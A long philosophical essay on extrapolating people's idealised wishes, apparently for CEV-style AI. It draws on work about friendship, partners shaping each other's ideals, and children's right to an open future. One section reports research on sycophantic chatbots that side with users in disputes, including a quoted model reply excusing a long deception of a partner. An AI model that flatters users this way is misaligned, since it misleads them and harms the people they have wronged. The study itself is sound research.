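In Aristotle's other puzzle, one friend stays as he was while the other comes to surpass him greatly in virtue. Aristotle asks whether the better man should go on treating him as a friend, and answers, "Surely he cannot." He compares them to boyhood friends, one of whom grows up while the other keeps the mind of a child. They no longer enjoy or dislike the same things, so they can't share a life, which for Aristotle is what friends most want to do. But he thinks the better man should still remember how close they were and make some allowance for it, much as we do more for friends than for strangers.

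Both puzzles improve one friend and leave the other unchanged. Suppose an AI takes two equally decent friends, extrapolates one through fifty years of learning and reflection, and compares the result with the other as he is today. It would find that the first has outgrown the second. If it extrapolated the other man instead, it would find the reverse. Each would learn that his wiser self would drop his friend, although neither is better than the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Friendship* mentions a debate about whether it is permissible to "trade up" when someone new comes along. Extrapolating people in this way would make nearly everyone look ready to trade up.

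Some people do outgrow a friend who could never have kept up, and Aristotle may have had them in mind. But he is more patient with a friend who has turned bad. He says we should help such a friend if he can still reform, and give him up only if we can't save him. Aristotle doesn't say whether a friend who has stayed the same deserves similar help, though it would be odd if that friend deserved less.

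At the end of his discussion, Aristotle also says that good friends become better by spending time together and correcting each other, each taking on the traits he approves of in the other. Bad friends make each other worse in the same way. So if one of two good friends has become far better and the other hasn't changed, either they have seen little of each other or the second was unusually resistant to the first's influence. An extrapolation that improves only one friend assumes some such separation or resistance.

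### How friends direct and interpret each other

Friends who take on each other's good traits presumably become more alike. In *Friendship and the Self* (1998), Dean Cocking and Jeanette Kennett argue that friends often shape each other without becoming alike. They reject two common accounts of close friendship. In the first, which derives from Aristotle, a friend is like a mirror because he resembles me, so I can learn what I am like by looking at him. In the second, people are close friends to the extent that they tell each other their secrets. Cocking and Kennett propose that a close friend is distinctively "receptive to being directed and interpreted" by the other. They call this being "drawn" by a friend, so philosophers call their account the drawing view.

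Lippitt (2007), in *Cracking the mirror*, recounts their example of direction, an invitation to the ballet. I have never cared for ballet, but when my friend Iris asks me to go with her, I go gladly because it is her interest. If a new colleague or an elderly aunt had asked, I would have needed some other reason, such as getting to know the colleague or a sense of duty to the aunt. I might come to love ballet and so become more like Iris, or I might never go again and still be glad I went. The friendship shows in my willingness to go because she likes it, whether or not I come to share her taste.

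The example of interpretation concerns John, who always likes to be right but doesn't notice this until Judy teases him about it. It becomes a running joke between them. He still insists that he is right, but now with some irony, and he may start to take himself less seriously with other people too. By teasing him, Judy has both told him something true about himself and changed it.

A mirror could only have shown John what was already there. Lippitt also quotes a case of two very different friends, a deeply cautious woman and a rather reckless man. She will never be as reckless as he is, but his recklessness attracts her, and he is fond of her caution. This contrast governs much of how they interact. He can learn how reckless he is by watching her be careful, which he could hardly learn from someone just like himself.

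The secrets account fails because a patient may tell his therapist things he has never told a friend, yet the therapist is not his friend. In *Intimate Relations*, a later essay that extends the drawing view to romantic love, Baltzly and Kennett note that the patient may also let the therapist direct and interpret him. But the influence runs only one way, and he goes to get better and stops once he is well. Friends influence each other and have no such goal.

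An extrapolator would handle some of this easily. In an example from Baltzly and Kennett, my friend has a sudden whim to go bowling, and I go because she is my friend. Before I met her, I could already have had a rule to do what my friends enjoy, within reason. This is dependence of content, and the extrapolator only needs to find out what she enjoys. It is harder if I take up tai chi because she does it and ten years later think that a good life includes that kind of discipline. John's case is harder still, since he couldn't have asked in advance for his fault to become a joke he was in on. Here the friendship has changed what the person thinks he ought to be like, which is dependence of formation.

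The philosopher Alexander Nehamas claims that we cannot know beforehand who we will become through a friendship. Baltzly and Kennett similarly write that to be open to someone as a friend or lover is to admit that "you are not entirely sure where this journey will take you." They think too much purpose can spoil a friendship. If Amelia discovers that Barbara befriended her to get into a better social set, she may feel used even though Barbara has otherwise behaved as a friend should.

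The claim that we cannot know who we will become through a friendship could mean two things. There may already be a fact about this that we are too badly informed to find, in which case an AI might do better. Or there may be several people we could become, and nothing about us now that makes one of them the person we ought to be, in which case more information wouldn't help.

### Two possible friendships

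Ruth is thirty and has just moved to a port town. In one possible life, her neighbour is Col, who makes woodcuts. One Sunday he asks her to hold the paper for him. By fifty she is a printmaker with a small reputation. She thinks most people never learn to look at anything properly, and she wishes she were better at it herself. In the other life, her neighbour is Hana, who helps sailors whose employers have abandoned them on board without pay. One evening Hana asks her to come out to a ship. By fifty Ruth knows a good deal of maritime law, and she wishes she were someone who never told a frightened man to ring back on Monday. Each Ruth is grateful for her friend and wouldn't exchange her life for the other.

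At thirty, Ruth has neither ideal. She draws a little and dislikes bullies, as many people do. She would endorse whichever ideal she came to have, because the friendship that gave it to her would also have shaped the standards by which she judged it. We therefore can't discover which ideal is really hers by asking which one she would endorse.

Baltzly and Kennett describe a similar change in a married couple, Jim and Tammy, who are conservative Christians. When their children start secondary school, Tammy wants a part-time job, and Jim thinks it at least somewhat wrong for her to work outside the home. Baltzly and Kennett think that if he remains responsive to her, he will almost certainly come to believe he had misread Scripture, and he will become a more liberal Christian. The later Jim approves of the change, but the earlier Jim would have seen it as a moral danger. His later approval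 is some evidence that the change was good, since people often regret what others have made of them. But if he had married someone stricter and become stricter himself, he would probably have approved of that change too.

Full information would not necessarily settle which ideal is Ruth's. A complete and accurate account of both lives might rule one out. If Hana were pocketing the sailors' money, Ruth's devotion to the cause would rest on a mistake, and she would presumably give it up on learning the truth. She might also learn that one of the lives ends in lasting misery. But if neither life contains a mistake of this kind, the result depends on which version of Ruth reads the account.

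Ruth at thirty would read it with the tastes she has now. She might choose the printmaker because she hates boats. Her choice would be informed, but it would give great weight to a dislike she would have lost in the second life. The printmaker at fifty could read every page about the sailors, admire the other Ruth and still prefer her own life, and the campaigner could do the same with the prints. They would disagree about what matters most even though they agreed about all the facts.

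We could instead imagine a Ruth who has lived both lives, remembers them, and can judge between them. But she would be a third person with a history that neither of the others has, and her judgment might depend on which life came first. If she had made prints for twenty years and then gone out to the ships, her work with the sailors might make the prints seem trivial. If she had come to the prints second, they might be a relief after years of other people's emergencies. She would also have had twenty years to form firm opinions before meeting her second friend, so that friend would have shaped her less. Her verdict would be interesting, but it isn't clear why a woman of thirty who has lived neither life should defer to it.

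Another suggestion is that Ruth had one ideal all along, such as spending her life on something worthwhile in good company, and that both lives fulfil it. This is probably true, and it explains why neither Ruth seems to have gone wrong. But an extrapolator can't use it to work out what she wants when the two lives conflict. If the town has an empty warehouse that could become either a print workshop or a sailors' hostel, the two Ruths will want different things, and either use would fit the general ideal.

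Baltzly and Kennett would not expect to find an answer. They consider a dispute about whether Sid, who loves Nancy, should promote what is really good for her or what she believes is good for her. Both sides assume that when the relationship begins, Nancy already has a definite idea of her good and there is already a definite fact about what it is. If friends and lovers partly make us who we are, they argue, then her idea of her good and the fact about it are both still partly unsettled at that point. They add that human nature limits how much people's good can vary. On this view, the facts about Ruth at thirty could rule out many lives and still leave at least two that would be equally hers. I know of no fact about her that would give a basis for choosing between them.

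CEV would treat the difference between the two Ruths as spread and leave the warehouse to the town, but Ruth may still ask which neighbour she should get to know. An AI could describe both lives to her and let her choose, though the description might affect the friendship. If she knocked on Hana's door because she had read that Hana would make her admirable, she would be a little like Barbara, who had her eye on the better social set.

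### What an adviser could predict

Someone might accept all this and still see no need to extrapolate Col. A well-informed adviser could study him as he is and predict how living next door to him for twenty years would affect Ruth, just as a doctor can predict how a damp flat will affect her lungs by considering the flat as it is.

This objection succeeds if Col will stay roughly as he is. Suppose he is fifty-eight, has worked in the same way since he was thirty and says much the same things to everyone he teaches. The adviser can then treat his influence as one more fact about Ruth's future. Many friendships also become easier to predict as they settle down. Baltzly and Kennett discuss Dan and Bill, who play pool on Thursdays and go to the football, and who have not tried anything new at each other's suggestion for years. They concede that friends shape each other most at the start and then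 tend towards an equilibrium. In their view, Dan and Bill are still close as long as each would respond if the other changed, for example if Dan became depressed. An adviser who knew Bill well could probably predict that response too. So the objection can still succeed if the friend changes, as long as he changes in ordinary ways.

The adviser does have to include the friend. *The Good of Friendship at the End of Life* (Mole 2015) argues that friends affect our characters in two ways. Mostly they cause us to change, as when regular visits lead someone to enjoy ballet. But sometimes, when we take a friend's account of us seriously, the account helps to make itself true, much as saying "I bet" in the right setting makes it true that you have bet. Mole suggests that a dying man who always liked to be right may value friends who treat this as a foible he was ironic about, because they help to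 make it a foible rather than a vice. If Mole is right, an adviser can't work out Judy's effect on John, add it to his mind and then leave her out, because a man who insists with a private smile that he is right is still just insisting unless someone else shares the joke. But the adviser can include Judy as she is, so this doesn't show that it must idealise her.

The objection fails when the friend is idealised too. Baltzly and Kennett open their essay with a couple who show this. Amanda has a gambling problem and has stolen her employer's payroll to cover her overdue mortgage. Bob, who loves her, agrees to give the police a false alibi, though he thinks it wrong and foolish. Baltzly and Kennett argue that he may be acting rationally, on a reason that comes from love and competes with morality. Cocking and Kennett had already argued in *Friendship and Moral Danger* (2000) that a friendship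 can lead us morally astray and still be real and valuable.

An adviser could study the actual Amanda and usefully warn Bob that, if he stays with her, he will probably become someone who lies to the police whenever she is in trouble. But Amanda may also wish she were different, and an extrapolator that takes everyone's wishes into account has to improve her too. The improved Amanda has stopped gambling and might be appalled that she ever asked for the alibi. How she changed could depend on whether Bob refused to lie or stood by her while she confessed, which would depend on how he was changing through being with her. The adviser can't first work out what the improved Amanda will be like and then predict her effect on Bob, because Bob's development is part of what produces her.

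The extrapolator might try improving each friend separately and then putting the results together. This could fail for the cautious friend and the reckless one. Once the cautious woman knows herself better, she sees how much she has missed and decides to live more as he does. The reckless man sees how many scrapes she could have spared him and decides to live more as she does. Each has adapted to what the other used to be like. When the extrapolator puts them together, he is now the more cautious of the two, and they are no better matched than before.

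If each could see the other changing, they would probably change less. She might take up climbing but go no further, because he had begun to check the ropes. There might be more than one point where they could settle, or they might decide that they liked the contrast and keep most of it. To find out, the adviser would have to extrapolate both of them together, a little at a time, letting each respond to the other's changes.

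## Couples: what experiments show about partners shaping each other

The cautious woman and the reckless man were invented, so how quickly they changed was an assumption. Psychologists have measured how real partners change each other, mostly in couples. Their studies usually begin by asking people who they would like to be, so they bear directly on CEV's condition that we be more the people we wished we were.

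### How a partner brings out an ideal

Michelangelo is supposed to have said that the figure is already in the marble and the sculptor only has to chip away the rest. Drigotas, Rusbult and colleagues (1999), in *Close partner as sculptor of the ideal self*, used the term "Michelangelo phenomenon" for the way one partner can help bring out the other's ideal self, meaning the skills, traits and achievements that person would like to have.

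*The Michelangelo Phenomenon*, a research review by Rusbult, Finkel and Kumashiro (2009), gives the example of Mary, who wants to be more sociable. Her partner John sees her as good company, or at least as someone who could be, so at a dinner party he steers the conversation towards one of her best stories, and she tells it. If this happens often enough, she becomes more sociable even when John isn't there, and so moves towards her ideal self. Psychologists call the way John sees her "perceptual affirmation" and the way he treats her "behavioural affirmation".

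John may do all this without planning it, simply because he finds her funny. He can also push her the other way by looking bored or telling her she was never any good at parties.

It matters what John is positive about. Rusbult and colleagues describe a study in which people considered 25 attributes, such as being warm or talkative, and said how desirable each was in general, whether it was part of their own ideal self, and whether their partner encouraged it. When a partner's encouragement matched the person's own ideals, it predicted progress towards the ideal self and a better relationship. Encouraging generally admired qualities made no difference once the researchers accounted for this match. If Mary wants to get fit, John will do her more good by supporting her exercise plan than by praising her taste in clothes.

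John also has to see what Mary is like now. In other studies, people did better when their partners both encouraged their ideals and recognised who they actually were, and each of these helped independently of the other.

### How strong the evidence is

Someone who is happy in her relationship may think well of both her partner and her own progress, even if the two are barely related. To get around this, Drigotas and colleagues questioned pairs of friends. One friend rated how affirming her dating partner was and how well she was doing with her goals, and the other answered the same questions about her. When the second friend described the partner as affirming, the first tended to report more progress. The 1999 paper covers four studies and reports strong links between affirmation and movement towards the ideal self.

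In another study, unpublished when Rusbult and colleagues reviewed it, researchers filmed married couples discussing a goal that was part of each person's ideal self. Trained coders rated how affirming each partner was. Four months later, people whose partners had been more affirming were more likely to say they had achieved the goal.

The most detailed results come from Rusbult, Kumashiro and colleagues (2009). In *The Part of Me That You Bring Out*, they asked whether it helps to have a partner who already has the qualities you want for yourself. They recruited 187 couples around Chapel Hill, North Carolina, who had recently moved in together, got engaged or married, or were about to do so. Each person listed six ideals, such as finishing a master's degree or being more selfless, and rated their progress towards each. They also rated how far their partner had the qualities they wanted for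 themselves. The researchers then filmed each couple having two six-minute conversations, one about each partner's ideals.

People who saw their own ideals in their partner scored higher on eight of nine measures of affirmation, progress and how well the couple got on. The exception was outside coders' rating of how motivated the person was to pursue the goal by the end of the conversation. The other two measures of progress were self-reported.

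A later round with 137 of these couples measured resemblance less directly. Everyone rated their partner on 26 attributes, such as being artistic or politically active, and in a separate task picked the five that best described who they would like to be. The researchers also questioned 191 of the couples' friends and had the couples keep diaries for eight days. Most of the links held up, but partners who resembled a person's ideal self also tended to resemble that person's actual self, which made the two effects hard to separate.

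When Rusbult and colleagues pooled their results, people whose partners were one standard deviation more affirming (a standard deviation is roughly how far a typical person is from the average) had moved, on average, 0.44 standard deviations further towards their ideals. Partners who resembled a person's ideal self also tended to be more affirming, but this link was weaker, at 0.23. Both links are moderate, and most of the evidence comes from comparing people at one point in time. John's encouragement may help Mary make progress, but it may also be easier to encourage someone who is already making progress.

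The researchers followed two of the samples for six months, which helps with this problem. One was 103 of the couples, and the other was 69 first-year students who answered questions about their dating relationships every two weeks. Affirmation predicted later progress even after allowing for earlier progress, but the effects were only 0.14 and 0.11. Progress towards the ideal self did not predict later improvement in how well the couples got on, and it only marginally predicted this among the students. People changed too little for the researchers to test the whole sequence over time.

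The only experiment with random assignment used imaginary partners. At the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, 160 people imagined meeting someone at a party while listening to a five-minute recording. Some heard that this person had many of the traits they wanted to have themselves, and others heard the opposite. The first group expected the person to bring out more of their best side than the second group did. This shows only what people expect of a promising stranger, because nobody in the experiment had the chance to change.

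A partner's encouragement therefore probably helps people become who they want to be, though the studies don't show by how much. Drigotas (2002), in *The Michelangelo phenomenon and personal well-being*, also found that people whose dating partners affirmed them had higher well-being, but that study again compared people at a single time, apart from checking two months later who had broken up.

### When the partner has a different ideal

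In Greek legend, Pygmalion carved a statue of a woman to his own taste and fell in love with it. Rusbult and colleagues use his name for a partner who encourages the qualities of his own ideal self in the other person, whatever that person wants. Suppose John has always wished he were a marathon runner, so he praises Mary whenever she goes for a run but takes no interest in the Dutch she is trying to learn. In their review, the researchers report that people whose partners behave like this tend to have lower well-being and worse relationships, and they advise against imposing one's ideal self on anyone else.

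John can have an ideal for Mary that he doesn't hold for himself. He may want a quiet wife, for example, without wanting to be quiet. In *Ideal Standards, the Self, and Flexibility of Ideals in Close Relationships*, people rated their ideal partner's warmth, attractiveness and status, and thought better of their relationship the more closely their actual partner matched that ideal. So John might become happier as Mary grew quieter, but his happiness wouldn't show whether she was becoming who she wanted to be.

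The Pygmalion findings are a reason for an extrapolator to get Mary's ideal from Mary rather than from John. That is easy with an ideal like learning Dutch, but harder when an ideal involves both of them. If John's ideal is to be a husband who spends his evenings at home talking to his wife, his ideal for himself includes an ideal for Mary, and an extrapolator couldn't remove the part about her without changing his ideal for himself.

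### What if the partner changes the ideal?

In Michelangelo's picture of sculpting, the figure is already in the stone before he starts carving. A theory of couples built on that picture fits dependence of fulfilment, where a partner helps someone reach an ideal they already have. It fits dependence of formation badly, because there the partner helps decide what the ideal is.

The measures have the same limitation. Rusbult and colleagues asked people to list their ideals and say how far they had moved towards them, so people judged their progress by the ideals they held when asked. A woman might want to be a surgeon when she meets her husband, who never takes it seriously, and five years later want to run a small bakery. If the bakery is going well, she would report a great deal of progress. Ruth would score highly in either of her two lives. The film study partly avoids this problem because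 the goal was set before the four months began, but it therefore leaves out any change in the goal.

A partner may also resemble my ideal because I got the ideal from him. Someone who marries a cellist may only then start wanting to be musical herself. In an earlier review of the research, *Self-processes in interdependent relationships*, Rusbult, Kumashiro and colleagues say that partners shape each other's "dispositions, values, and behavioral tendencies". Of these, values matter most for dependence of formation, but progress towards an ideal is a poor measure of whether someone's values have changed.

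For *Shared Experiences and the Similarity of Personalities* (1992), Caspi, Herbener and Ozer followed married couples for years to see whether their values grew more alike. Spouses who were alike at the start tended to stay alike, but couples didn't become more similar over time. This counts against a simple picture in which husband and wife slowly merge, but not against dependence of formation in general, because one person can change another without making him more like herself, as Judy did by teasing her friend.

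Rusbult and colleagues leave a related possibility for future research. If Robert has the qualities Elizabeth wants, and being with him helps her acquire them, she should gradually come to resemble him. But if Robert is also moving towards what he admires in her, they could end up no more alike than before, like the cautious woman and the reckless man.

A better test would be to ask both partners to choose and rank their ideals every year, then see whether his ideals in one year predict changes in hers by the next. Even then, both might be changing because they had children or moved to a new town together. Being sure that he caused the change in her would require comparing the same woman married to two different men, which nobody can do.

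### The couple as one system

In the Michelangelo studies, one person has a goal and the other helps or gets in the way, even if they later swap places. In *Transactive Goal Dynamics* (2015), Fitzsimons, Finkel and vanDellen drop that division of roles and propose treating two people who depend on each other as a single system that regulates itself. Each partner has goals for herself, for the other and for the two of them together, and all these goals affect one another.

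Suppose Priya wants to qualify as a nurse and would like her husband Martin to drink less, and both of them want to get out of debt. Martin takes over the cooking so that Priya can study, which helps her pass her exams. Cooking also keeps him out of the pub, so he drinks less and they save money. A researcher who recorded only what each of them did for their own goals would miss most of the explanation for these changes.

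The theory allows for more dependence of formation than the Michelangelo model does, because one partner's goals can create new goals in the other. It also suggests why improving one person can go wrong. If an extrapolator gave Priya perfect self-discipline and left Martin unchanged, she might no longer need him to cook, and he might go back to the pub. To predict what either of them would do, the extrapolator would have to model both.

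But two people can form one system for prediction and still have separate wishes. If Priya gave up nursing to take a better-paid job she disliked, the debts might disappear and the household might run smoothly. The couple would be doing well on most of its goals, but Priya would have lost the one she cared about most. The same problem arises in marriages where one partner habitually defers to the other. So the theory gives an extrapolator a good reason to model Priya and Martin together, but not to stop asking what each of them wants.

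### Promoting someone's good or sharing her ends

Psychologists can find out whether John's encouragement helps Mary, but not whether loving her means helping her in this way. Both sides in the dispute about Sid and Nancy assumed that Sid should promote Nancy's good. The philosopher Kyla Ebels-Duggan rejects that assumption in *Against Beneficence* (2008). She argues that loving another adult means sharing her ends, the things she has set out to do, rather than acting as her benefactor.

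Suppose Mary decides to learn Dutch. A benefactor would ask whether learning Dutch will make her life go better, and might conclude that Italian would suit her more. He would treat her choice mainly as evidence about what would be good for her. Someone who shares her ends takes her choice as a reason to help, for example by testing her on verbs. He can tell her he thinks Dutch is a waste of time, but he treats the decision as hers. Ebels-Duggan thinks the benefactor's attitude is out of place between equals because it puts one of them in charge of the other's life.

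Two perfect benefactors would also have trouble planning a holiday together. Suppose John wants whatever is best for Mary, and Mary wants whatever is best for John. If neither says where they would like to go, neither gives the other a preference to share.

The best defense of beneficence starts with people whose ends are bad for them. Amanda wanted to hide her theft, and Bob shared that end by agreeing to lie for her. It is hard to believe that this was more loving than thinking about her good would have been. Ebels-Duggan can answer that sharing ends goes in both directions, so Bob doesn't have to take on an end he can't accept and can argue with Amanda about it. That works as long as Amanda can listen. But if she is about to gamble away the rent and nobody can reason with her, a loving partner may well hide her bank card, acting for her good against her choice. So love seems to need some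 beneficence for emergencies, even if Ebels-Duggan is right about how two people should treat each other the rest of the time.

An AI that acted on Mary's extrapolated volition would begin with what Mary wants, as someone who shares her ends does. But even if its predictions were good, it would be more like a benefactor when it acted on wishes she hasn't formed yet.

The difference matters most for ends that a couple have together, such as how to bring up their children. If these ends are theirs because they have both agreed to them, neither John's extrapolated volition nor Mary's can settle them. An AI might correctly predict that an idealised John and Mary would agree to move to Rotterdam, but the actual John and Mary would still not have agreed, and they might reasonably want to talk it over first.

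### Chatbots that hear one side of a quarrel

People already take their quarrels to AI systems, which usually get only one side's account. In one test scenario described by Stanford (2026), a user asked whether they were wrong to pretend to their girlfriend for two years that they were unemployed. The model answered that this, "while unconventional", seemed to come from a genuine wish to understand the relationship.

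Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied answers of this kind in a 2025 preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, and added another experiment for the version published in *Science* (2026). They define sycophancy as flattering users or agreeing with them excessively. The 11 AI models they tested endorsed what users had done 49 per cent more often than people did. The tests included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that all of these posters were, but the models took the poster's side in 51 per cent of cases. The researchers ran the tests between March and August 2025, so newer models may be more or less sycophantic.

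They then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, people imagined being in the wrong in a dispute taken from the forum and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of two versions of GPT-4o. One was instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable.

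After the live conversations, people who talked to the flattering version rated themselves about one point higher on a seven-point scale of how much they were in the right. They were also about half a point less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologising or changing their behaviour. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. When participants wrote to the other person, 75 per cent of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had read a flattering one.

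People still preferred the flattering replies and said they were more likely to return for advice. Stanford reports that they also rated both kinds of AI as equally objective. People trusted a reply less when they were told it came from an AI, but it influenced them just as much.

This study measures how flattery affects people who have given their own side of a story. It doesn't measure idealised wishes, because neither version of the chatbot tried to predict what the user would want after learning more or thinking for longer, and each version's verdict was fixed before the user typed anything. The results therefore can't show whether extrapolating one party to a quarrel would work.

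The experiments are also limited as evidence about flattery. They had no neutral condition because, Cheng and colleagues explain, people often took supposedly neutral replies as support. Some of the difference may therefore come from the critical replies making people more apologetic. The experiments measured what people intended to do and didn't check whether anyone later apologised. In the live conversations, the conflicts were deliberately ambiguous and nobody heard from the other person, so some participants who decided not to apologise may have been right.

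The flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view, though this result was exploratory. An adviser could easily be told to consider the other person, but it would still have to rely on the user's description of them. The man who lied about his job can describe how his girlfriend behaved when she thought he was out of work, but he is a poor source on what she would have wanted to know. An extrapolator that used only his account of her would be improving him in relation to a partly imaginary person.

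The comparison with human advice has drawn criticism too. In July 2026 *Science* published a letter by Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University, who regards sycophancy as a predictable result of training models on signals from their users (quoted on the blog Simanaitis Says, 2026). In their reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Cheng and colleagues accept that the right human comparison depends on what role people expect an AI to play. They had compared the models with strangers who had no stake in the conflict. Someone close to the user might judge differently, because they care about the friendship and will have to live with the consequences of their advice. Cheng and colleagues say it is still unknown whether the models would differ more or less from such people.

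## Parent and child: when one party is still being formed

Two quarrelling partners each have wishes that an extrapolator could start from. A six-month-old baby wants milk, sleep and its mother, but has no opinion about what sort of person to become, and what its parents do over the next few years will help decide that. Shun's story was about what a grown son owes his father. In infancy, the parents owe most of the duties, and they owe them to a person who is still being formed.

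### An infant extrapolated alone

Yudkowsky discusses infants while arguing against an AI that gives each individual their own extrapolated wish. He fears that if the builders took this idea too literally, the AI might turn babies into "super-infants" instead of letting them become human. He doesn't spell out how, but suppose the AI lets a baby know more and think faster. The baby's starting wishes are still about milk and warmth, so the result could be an extremely clever mind that uses its intelligence to stay fed and warm. It might never want to talk or make friends. The expectation that a baby will grow into a human adult comes from its genes and its parents, and at six months, Yudkowsky writes, it is "not actually in infant psychologies". He has a similar worry about people with brain damage or Alzheimer's disease, who might not want what the rest of us would consider rescue.

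A baby's wishes involve other people. It cries for its mother and stares at faces, so even a strictly individual extrapolation would have to include her. But wanting its mother is different from wanting to grow up, and a baby that could keep her beside it for ever might have everything it wanted. The condition that we be "more the people we wished we were" doesn't help either, because a baby doesn't wish to be any particular kind of person.

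Yudkowsky concludes that anyone who builds the AI on individual volitions has already made a moral choice about infants, perhaps without noticing. He would rather start from the volition of humanity as a whole, so that the wishes of parents and everyone else count too. He guesses that most people, once extrapolated, would accept that people sometimes affect one another without consent.

He admits the moral answer "isn't obvious". A civilisation of the thirty-second century, used to much stranger minds, might see nothing wrong with letting babies go their own way. Or it might require every child to grow to about eighteen before deciding what to become next. He imagines later generations condemning him for endangering the free will of infants, but says that in that case the majority of extrapolated volitions would correct his mistake and no harm would be done.

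That is a sensible attitude for a programmer who doesn't want to settle the matter for everyone else. But everyone in that majority was once a baby whom other people raised to be human. Nearly all of them will agree that this was good for them, and they are probably right, but we would expect them to agree anyway, just as a population of super-infants might be equally pleased with how it turned out.

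### Feinberg's circle

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg ran into the same difficulty in "The Child's Right to an Open Future" (1980), which Murdoch (2014) discusses in detail in *Re-defining an Open Future*. Adults have some rights that young children can't use, such as the right to choose a religion. Feinberg holds that adults must keep these rights in trust for a child until she is old enough to use them, and that an adult's actions can violate them long before then. Cutting off a baby's legs, for example, violates her right to walk, although she can't walk yet. He calls these rights, taken together, a right to an open future.

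This right protects the adult whom the child will become. That adult doesn't exist yet, and her character will depend partly on how people treat the child. Feinberg saw that this could make his account circular in two ways. The first concerns self-determination. If a grown woman is to have determined her own life, she must have had a self that did the determining. She can't have made that self on her own, because she would have needed an earlier self to make it, and so on without end. The second concerns her good, which Feinberg understands as the fulfilment of her interests. Her parents can't just identify her interests and promote them, because her interests will depend partly on which ones they decide to encourage.

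An extrapolator would face the same circularity if it asked the grown woman whether her parents had raised her well. If they had raised her to love hymns and hard work, she would judge her childhood by how well it prepared her for them. Her upbringing helped produce her approval of it, much as Jim's marriage to Tammy helped produce his approval of his more liberal faith.

### Amish children and high school

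Feinberg tried out his idea on *Wisconsin v. Yoder*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1972 (Teaching American History has an abridged text of the opinions). Wisconsin required children to attend school until they were 16. Three fathers from Amish communities, which live apart from modern society for religious reasons, took their children out after the eighth grade, at 14 and 15. A county court convicted the fathers and fined them $5 each. The fathers said that sending the children to high school would endanger the children's salvation as well as their own. At that age, Amish children learn farm and household work by doing it, and they prepare for adult baptism in late adolescence, when they voluntarily bind themselves to the rules of the church.

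The Court sided with the fathers. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that one or two more years of school would do little to make these children better citizens or better able to support themselves. Wisconsin had argued that some of them would leave the community and be badly prepared for life outside. Burger called this "highly speculative" and saw no specific evidence that people were leaving. Justice Byron White agreed with the result but pointed out that many Amish children did leave once they came of age (Morgan, 1986, *Wisconsin v. Yoder 406 U.S. 205 (1972)*).

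Burger gave weight to the fathers' claim because a child has to acquire Amish attitudes in early adolescence if she is ever to acquire them. But that is also the best reason to worry about letting the parents decide. By the time a girl freely chooses baptism at eighteen, the community has spent several years preparing her to choose it.

Justice William Douglas, who dissented in part, wanted to know what the children thought. Foster (2009), in *Wisconsin v. Yoder (1972)*, quotes his complaint that the Court's opinions were full of talk about parents' power over education, when children had constitutional interests of their own. Frieda Yoder, one of the children, had testified that her religious beliefs were against high school, so Douglas accepted the exemption for her father, but he wouldn't assume that the other two children agreed. He wrote that a child might want to be "a pianist or an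 astronaut or an oceanographer" and would have to break with Amish tradition to do it. Justice Potter Stewart replied that nothing in the record suggested that the children's religious beliefs differed from their parents'.

Douglas was surely right that someone should ask the child. A fourteen-year-old has views, and asking her is the only way to find out whether she already disagrees with her parents. But Frieda answered after a childhood in an Amish home, so her answer couldn't show what she would have wanted if she had grown up elsewhere.

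An extrapolator could work out what Frieda would want if she knew what high school teaches, but that wouldn't clearly settle the question either. According to Burger's summary of the Amish view, high school also teaches competitiveness and worldly success, and it surrounds a child with classmates who admire both. Frieda could read the chemistry textbook at home and still not know what it is like to want to be a chemist. If the extrapolator gave her that knowledge too, by simulating two years among those classmates, it would give her a different adolescence.

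Feinberg objected to part of the Court's reasoning, though he didn't say it had reached the wrong result. Burger had argued that if the state insisted on high school, it would largely determine the child's religious future. Feinberg replied that the state should step in only to let the child determine her own future later. Bandman (2001), in *A Friendly Critique of a Child's Right to an Open Future*, reads him as agreeing with White that two years of school made little difference to the child but might decide whether the Amish sect survived. Bandman finds this baffling in someone who wanted children to enter adult life with as many opportunities as possible, and asks how many pupils who miss the ninth and tenth grades ever go back for the eleventh.

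That is a fair question. But Bandman also argues that if someone had overruled the parents and sent one of these girls, Barbara, to high school, she and her parents might have been grateful afterwards. They might, but Barbara might have been just as grateful if she had stayed on the farm. Because of Feinberg's circle, we couldn't use her gratitude to judge which decision was better.

### How far Feinberg's way out works

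Feinberg argued that both halves of the puzzle are exaggerated. A child's character is never wholly unformed, and a person doesn't need a finished character before she can begin to determine her own life. A baby has leanings from the beginning, which come from heredity and its earliest surroundings, and Feinberg says parents have to respect them. The child therefore plays some part in shaping herself, and that part grows as she does. At each stage, the self that helps make the next one was itself formed by outside influences and an earlier, less formed self.

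Suppose a three-year-old boy pulls things apart, and his parents give him a broken clock and see what he does with it. At eight he asks for tools, and at sixteen he can explain why he would rather mend things than sell them. He clearly had a part in forming his character, though he did not choose it from scratch.

This deals with the endless regress and gives an extrapolator a starting point and a way to compare upbringings. Murdoch adds that a child's part in making his own life might shrink at each stage instead of growing if his parents discourage his early leanings and keep out every influence but their own. An extrapolator could look at how often the boy's responses changed what his parents did next, and reject any upbringing in which his responses almost never had an effect.

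Several upbringings would pass that test, though. A boy who pulls things apart might become an engineer in Milwaukee or repair threshing machines on an Amish farm. In both lives, his early inclination influenced what he became, and he took a growing part in deciding it. Feinberg explains how each man could have shaped his own life, but not how parents should choose between the two upbringings.

Some early leanings also deserve no respect, such as the strong natural tendency a toddler may have to hit his sister. Ebels-Duggan, who argued that love means sharing someone's ends, describes a "liberal dilemma of childrearing" in the online profile *Featured Philosop-her*. Parents have to shape their children's values, although we usually think it wrong to impose our idea of a good life on others. She points out that good parents also put some options out of reach. If they bring up a daughter who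 couldn't bring herself to torment a dog, they have closed off one of her possible futures, but nobody would say they had wronged her.

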